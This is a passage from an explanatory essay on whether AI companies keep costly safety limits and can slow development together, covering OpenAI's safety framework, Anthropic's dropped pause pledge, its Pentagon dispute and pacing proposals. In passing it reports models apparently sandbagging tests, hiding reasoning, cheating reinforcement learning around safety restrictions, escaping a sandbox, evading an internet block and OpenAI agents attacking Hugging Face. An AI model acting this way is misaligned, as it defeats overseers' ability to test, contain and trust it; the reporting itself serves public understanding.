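Companies also set their own thresholds. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a research organisation in Boston, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but points out that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Outsiders cannot say whether Mythos Preview would have received the same rating. Astra did go through a voluntary White House review before its launch, and Sam Altman said officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. We cannot tell from his account how demanding the review was.

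Different testers can rate the same model differently. OpenAI found little change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed on them. OpenAI did find more signs that this model could tell when it was being tested. If models increasingly behave differently during tests, a rating below a threshold will be less reliable.

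A company that decides not to release a model can still use it. OpenAI's staff used Astra as a programming assistant before its launch, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that each version had to pass first and a period of restricted use. On 20 September an internal research model, which was separate from GPT-6.1 Astra and had never been used by customers, got around a block on internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

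### Models that staff do not want to release

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Some thought engineers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

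The employees had two main technical worries. One was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. A capable model can learn to get the reward by cheating, including by getting around its safety restrictions. The other was that models increasingly hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher, who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

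Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

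These employees know more about the models than outsiders do, but they are a self-selected group, and most readers read their views in anonymous quotations. Inc. Russia points out that nobody can check the claims independently while the companies keep the details of the models secret. The report is still useful evidence about the companies because it shows that their staff disagree about whether safeguards like those used for Astra will work on the next models.

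The companies have discussed selling limited access to businesses, scientists and mathematicians, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They have also discussed keeping some models entirely for their own use. That would keep customers from misusing them, but Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company could also use such a model to build its successor, and outsiders would know even less about what it can do.

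## Do companies keep ethical limits that cost them money?

In November 2026, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost. By then, the company had already dropped one commitment of that kind and was in court over another. Technology companies limit themselves mainly by promising to meet safety standards and by refusing certain customers or uses. If a company keeps a limit that loses it money, that is evidence against the claim that profit always wins.

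### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to cover the possibility that a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In that case, the company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". It must first confirm that the rival has really done this. The framework sets three more conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
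- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose, for example, that 100 criminals want help with a cyberattack and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards would stop only 20. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 82 of the criminals can now get help from at least one of the models. Even if OpenAI stopped all 100, 80 could get help from the rival's model. OpenAI's safeguards still inconvenience honest customers but prevent far fewer attacks.

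But OpenAI could then relax its safeguards until they stopped only 21 criminals and still be stricter than its rival. About 96 of the 100 would get help, up from 82, and OpenAI itself would decide whether those 14 extra criminals were a meaningful increase in risk. If both companies followed this rule, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, since each would have to stay stricter than the other, but one company without such a rule could lower the standard for both.

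Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI had said in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its other policies would deal with it.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, two weeks before it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

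OpenAI has accepted some expensive precautions. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the extra computing cost of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. The company also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September and says it lost ground to competitors as a result. These pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's own systems had escaped its controls, so they don't show whether the company would stop because of a warning alone.

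### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company, in September 2023. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

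Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. It argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Slashdot, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

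In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and said that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

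In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. A company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason not to announce the crossing.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it has not yet matched them. Both situations are likely to be rare. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic overtook one another several times in the autumn of 2026, so none had the secure lead that the first situation requires. The second can't arise if even one competitor with such a model is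 reckless or secretive.

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, and they worry that companies that copied its original policy will weaken theirs too. A pause would also have signaled danger to the public more strongly than admitting high risk in a report can. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had thought the pledge was binding.

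But the pledge had always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor heading for imminent catastrophe. A later version extended the exception to any competitor about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they concluded it was better to drop the pledge openly than to keep it and use the exception. They also welcomed the regular risk reports that Anthropic promised in its place, though the company still largely assesses itself.

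Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the pledge had not cost it anything when it gave the pledge up. It kept its existing safeguards. Its stated reason is also hard to separate from a commercial one, because staying at the frontier protects both its research and its revenue.

Observers can tell the two motives apart when a company can keep using a model for research but give up the income from selling it. Anthropic faced that choice two months later with Claude Mythos Preview and gave up most of the income. This suggests that its concern for research was more than an excuse, and that a company can show restraint even when no written pledge requires it.

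### Scoring promises against conduct

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the original wording of the commitments to create 30 yes-or-no tests. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each test where they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

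The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. They did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files that anyone would need to copy a model. The average score for this was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company could miss a point without breaking a promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some promises were also a poor fit for some signatories. The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, and several of the later signatories mostly did not build models.

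The scores are weak evidence of whether companies keep limits that cost them money, because every test counts equally. A company earns one point for offering a prize to people who find flaws and one point for running a programme to detect employees who might steal a model, although the second could cost far more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success and require companies to report their progress.

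Google fell short more clearly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had promised, at the White House and again at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, to publish information about the safety of its important models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, but did not publish a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitment. A model card costs very little compared with training a model, so Google was more likely trying to avoid a delay than to save the money.

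The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. A company that promised little can get a poor grade without breaking any promise.

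### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When Google's part in it became known in 2018, several thousand employees signed a petition against it and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

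The contract was worth at most a few tens of millions of dollars at first, though leaked emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.2 per cent of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company. Later that year Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion military cloud computing contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

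Other companies took over the work on Maven. Palantir became the main supplier, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on one of its Maven contracts to about $1.3 billion. By then Google had returned to military work. Since 2022 it had shared a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

In February 2025, Google removed its promise about weapons and surveillance, which had lasted almost seven years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the decision by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The change removed an obstacle to building weapons, though it did not show that Google had started to build them.

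Google's staff also had less influence than in 2018. In April 2024 the company fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### Facial recognition for the police

Three companies limited their sales of facial recognition over four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Researchers had shown that such software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people, and critics feared that police would use it to track protesters. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

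None of the three companies gave up much revenue. Smaller companies such as Clearview AI already supplied many police forces and continued to.

The limits lasted, but they were narrower than they had sounded. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, yet the US Justice Department disclosed in early 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that would let police and immigration officers match faces. IBM could argue that this was not the general-purpose software it had given up. Microsoft kept its rule and in 2024 also barred American police from using its OpenAI-based cloud service for facial recognition.

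### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

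Negotiations failed in February 2026. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, even if they accept Anthropic's terms.

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Trump's order. Sam Altman said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, a principle Anthropic had rejected. Its restriction on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about the surveillance of Americans.

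Anthropic went to court twice because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

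On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but decided that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic, which builds restrictions into Claude, might add others that interfered with military work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

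Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 26 October 2026). If the September decision stands, any company that sells the Pentagon AI with built-in ethical restrictions will run a similar risk.

The $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic. By the summer of 2026, that was little more than one day's revenue, though the company was smaller when it refused the Pentagon's terms. The designation could cost much more. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that some customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic still kept its two restrictions.

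### Why some limits lasted

| Limit | Business at stake | Who else did the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Small at first, later billions of dollars | Palantir and others | Dropped in 2025 |
| IBM: no general-purpose facial recognition (2020) | Small | Clearview AI and others | Won a British biometrics contract in 2023 |
| Amazon: no facial recognition for police (2020) | Small | Clearview AI and others | Extended, but the FBI began a project with it |
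| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police (2020) | Small | Clearview AI and others | Kept and widened |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards (2023) | Potentially most of the company's growth | Rival developers, it expected | Dropped in 2026 before it applied |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (2026) | A $200 million contract, then sales to defence contractors | OpenAI, on looser terms | Kept so far |

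The size of the loss explains most of these outcomes. Microsoft could easily afford to keep its promise about the police. Google dropped its promise about weapons after military computing became a large market. Anthropic's pause pledge threatened its whole position, because a company that stops improving its models may lose all its customers to a competitor with better ones, rather than just the revenue from one customer it refuses. This also explains why competition affected the two kinds of limit differently. Google stayed out of weapons work for years after Palantir replaced it, while Anthropic gave up its pledge merely because it expected rivals to keep developing their models.

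Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits this explanation less well, since the company kept its two restrictions after the potential cost had risen far above the value of the contract. Publicity may have helped, because Amodei had defended the restrictions publicly and a retreat would have damaged his standing with staff and customers who had chosen Anthropic for its principles. Google, by contrast, changed its principles when it chose to, with no customer publicly demanding it.

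Employees had the most influence at Google in 2018, when thousands of them objected to one small contract and could cause the company more trouble than the contract was worth. Six years later, a much smaller group opposed a larger contract, and Google fired protesters instead of giving in.

The wording of a limit also affects how long it lasts. Microsoft promised to refuse police customers *until* a national law existed, and the refusal continued because Congress did not pass one in the years that followed. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only *if* it has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful, so it can go ahead when it lacks good evidence about its competitors.

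Laws can penalize companies for breaking their promises. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though a finding that it broke the law could do further damage. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic also keeps a separate document to meet its legal obligations, so most of its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

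## Can rival companies slow down together?

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it expected its competitors to carry on. If every company reasons this way, they may all move faster than any of them wants. In autumn 2026, the heads of several AI companies said they supported *pacing*, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### A game that depends on trust

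In the earlier game between two companies, being fast paid better whatever the rival did. But a serious accident at one company could bring public anger and strict laws down on the other as well. If that prospect matters enough, a company does best when both are careful. The payoffs, again in made-up units, might look like this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 4 | 1 |
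| **Fast** | 3 | 2 |

Each company now does best by matching its rival. If its rival is careful, it earns 4 by being careful and 3 by being fast. If its rival is fast, it earns 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts.

The company has to choose before it knows what its rival will do. If *q* is the chance that the rival is careful, the company can expect to earn:

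- 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* by being careful;
- 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* by being fast.

If *q* is the chance that a company's rival will be careful, the company expects a payoff of 1 + 3*q* from caution and 2 + *q* from speed, so caution is better when *q* is above 50 per cent. A company that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to be careful expects 3.1 from caution and 2.7 from speed. At 30 per cent, it expects 1.9 from caution and 2.3 from speed.

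Trust becomes harder with more companies. If one reckless rival is enough to spoil the benefits of caution, a company needs all its rivals to be careful. With three rivals deciding independently, each must be about 80 per cent likely to be careful for there to be an even chance that all three are, since 0.8<sup>3</sup> is just over one half. With six rivals, each must be about 90 per cent likely to be careful.

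A company needs less trust in its rival if it would lose less by being careful alone. Suppose a rich company with a long lead earns 1.5 instead of 1 in that case. It should then choose caution whenever its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same.

### A belief that makes itself true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Depositors hear that the bank is about to collapse and rush to withdraw their money. The bank can't turn its loans into cash quickly enough, so it collapses. The rumour was false at first, but the depositors made it true by acting on it.

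Two AI companies can do the same. If each thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to move fast, both will move fast, and each will take the other's speed as proof that it was right. Each earns 2 instead of the 4 it could have earned. This is a precise version of Fisher and Severini's suggestion that AGI might become inevitable largely because powerful competitors believed it was.

Merton pointed out that bank failures became much rarer after the US government began to insure deposits. Depositors no longer had to guess what other depositors would do. Similarly, a law that bound every AI company could save each one from having to guess whether its rivals would slow down.

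But beliefs have this power only if a company does better by being cautious when its rivals are cautious too. If it does better by racing whatever its rivals do, it will race even if it trusts them completely. Statements from inside the industry don't show which of these two games the companies are playing. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, says that some people who build AI "want to be stopped by an external force" but feel unable to stop on their own. People would say these things in either game, because in both of them companies do better if all are cautious than if all race. To tell the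 games apart, we would have to see what a company does once it is sure that its rivals are being cautious.

Believing that AI is inevitable might also make the public less willing to regulate it. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments on other policies. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told some people that a lower speed limit in cities would definitely take effect, and others that it probably would but that politicians could still vote it down. Compared with a third group, the first group supported the limit more and the second supported it less.

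If people react to AI the same way, a forecast that AI is certain would weaken resistance, while a forecast that it is merely likely would strengthen it. However, a speed limit is a small, familiar inconvenience, whereas people might lose their jobs to AI. Researchers could test this directly by giving people different forecasts about AI and asking which laws they support.

### OpenAI's two pauses

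OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed environment for testing). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

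The second pause followed the September incident in which a research model got onto the internet. Accounts differ about when the pause began, partly because the press reported it several days later and the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents. But the Indian news agency ANI quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause started, so the pause began on 20 September, the day of the incident.

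OpenAI spent those days testing its defences. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. Outsiders have only partly confirmed the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

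NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure. Still, the company stopped without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that fear of falling behind does not prevent every pause. But the pause lasted eleven days, much less than the year or two that some safety researchers want.

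### The calls to slow down

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, between OpenAI's first and second pauses. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage.

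Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of work on better models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
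- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his competitors agreed within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI may have given up little by waiting, since it had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, according to the Hindustan Times.

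Endorsements like these are weak evidence of what a company will do. In the trust game, a company that plans to be fast earns 3 against a careful rival and only 2 against a fast one, so it has a reason to recommend caution to everyone else. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

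Outside evaluators could make the promises easier to believe. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

President Trump showed no interest in a slowdown. The day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware.

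On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and none of those measures slows a company down by itself. An honest auditor could still make each company more confident about what the others are doing.

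### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A company can decide on its own to train its next model more slowly. If it agrees with its rivals to do the same, a court may treat the agreement like a deal between carmakers to make fewer cars. In the trust game, a company can lawfully choose caution and risk earning 1, but it takes a legal risk if it negotiates with rivals for the outcome in which everyone earns 4.

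Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The companies did not get one. Altman replied that they could begin some of the work without an exemption. He is probably right about sharing methods for testing models, which is much less likely to break the law than agreeing on how fast to develop them.

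Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September. They claim the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they don't object to each company slowing down by itself. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, is a proposed class action, but no court had certified a class by early October, according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

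The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. At least in public, none of the four leaders promised the others to move at a particular speed. Even if the subscribers can prove one, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the ban and held that defendants cannot excuse such a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

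Critics also doubt that the companies need an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for one "a ruse".

Companies have two safer ways to influence one another. They can jointly ask for a law, since antitrust law generally protects lobbying even for laws that would reduce competition, or one company can set an example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up everyone else.

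In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example does more harm than good. It encourages other companies to adopt Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers inadequate, and to race towards superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, himself says a company can set an example from second place.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

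Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The extra time would let Anthropic protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

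The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had moved earlier. It said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. In the meantime, it is withholding new frontier models from general release.

Amodei also announced a second measure, which has received less attention. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The trust game would lead us to expect this gap, since a company can wait longer without falling behind when its rivals must wait too. A company that disliked restraint but wanted to look responsible might also choose a short wait for itself.

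Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays from the project's forecasting model:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

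These figures assume that the waiting period applies throughout AI's rapid improvement. By contrast, the six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The company can use that research to train a better model in January than it would have trained in November.

Lifland calls the estimates for the longer waiting period highly uncertain and suspects that the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. Amodei accepts that smaller research projects will make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

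Outsiders can't easily check the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October. This makes the delay more likely to be real, since a false statement in a prospectus could lead to prosecution. But it also means Amodei was presenting the delay as a new act of leadership when the company had already told investors about it.

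Not all of Anthropic's rivals slowed down with it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's first essay. Google may have trained those models before September, so the dates of its next training runs would be better evidence of whether it slowed down.

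### OpenAI's proposal for a common measure

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which the industry could raise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, which in the trust game means not knowing *q*.

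OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures despite their commercial value. Rivals would then have some idea of how fast it is moving.

The number depends on which text a company uses and how it divides that text into pieces, so different companies' figures may not be comparable. UA.News reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this weakness. UA.News also criticises the proposal for not explaining what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan is more specific on both points, because he wants government agencies to be able to block dangerous training and releases.

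Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep caution from becoming "a competitive disadvantage". A published measure of AI progress would help only if outsiders could check it. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities applies here, because a company that can understate its progress can also pretend to slow down.

### What investors did

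Shareholders do not always punish restraint. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened on 30 November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed about 16 per cent up, at a record $106.45.

However, the delay may not have caused the rise. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on an investors' website, explains that a major share index added Anthropic at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that copy the index to buy. Those funds usually buy near the close, so their buying explains the later gains better than the first 7 per cent, though other traders may have bought early to sell to them. The shares were also already recovering. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports that they closed at $81.91 on 24 November, just below the issue price of $83. A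 16 per cent rise to $106.45 implies a previous close of about $92, so the price had gained about 12 per cent before Amodei said anything.

Investors who read the prospectus already knew about a delay, so their reaction is weak evidence of what they would do if a company surprised them with one. But the price does show that a six-week delay didn't frighten many of them.

The share sale is better evidence. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, while Anthropic was preparing to list, and investors still wanted so many shares that the company raised the price and size of the offering. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had helped lead an earlier funding round, said that month that "the market knows how to price risk". The Hindustan Times gives another explanation for investors' calm. It expected slower progress to have little effect on Anthropic's revenue, because the company's models were already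 capable enough for most business customers. Investors may have tolerated the slowdown because they also expected it to cost Anthropic little revenue.

UNN suggests that Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 60 because of pressure from investors. It cites no investor who asked for the shorter period, and fear of competition from OpenAI and Google would explain the choice equally well.

### Four explanations for the slowdown

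The companies say they want to slow down for safety. Their critics suggest other motives: saving money, limiting competition and avoiding harsher regulation. A company could have several of these motives at once.

Saving money is the least convincing motive for Anthropic's delay. The company lost $567 million on its operations between July and September, but it had large reserves and had just raised $81 billion. Most of its computing contracts also require it to pay whether or not it uses the chips. A delay could still free some chips to serve paying customers, so a jump in sales with no rise in computing costs would support a financial motive.

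A cartel makes more economic sense because, if every company slows down, each can spend less on training without losing customers to the others. The Hindustan Times adds that a pause might help Anthropic and OpenAI if it also restrained the developers of cheap open models, who are taking business from them. But a cartel gives no company a reason to hold back alone, which Anthropic says it is doing.

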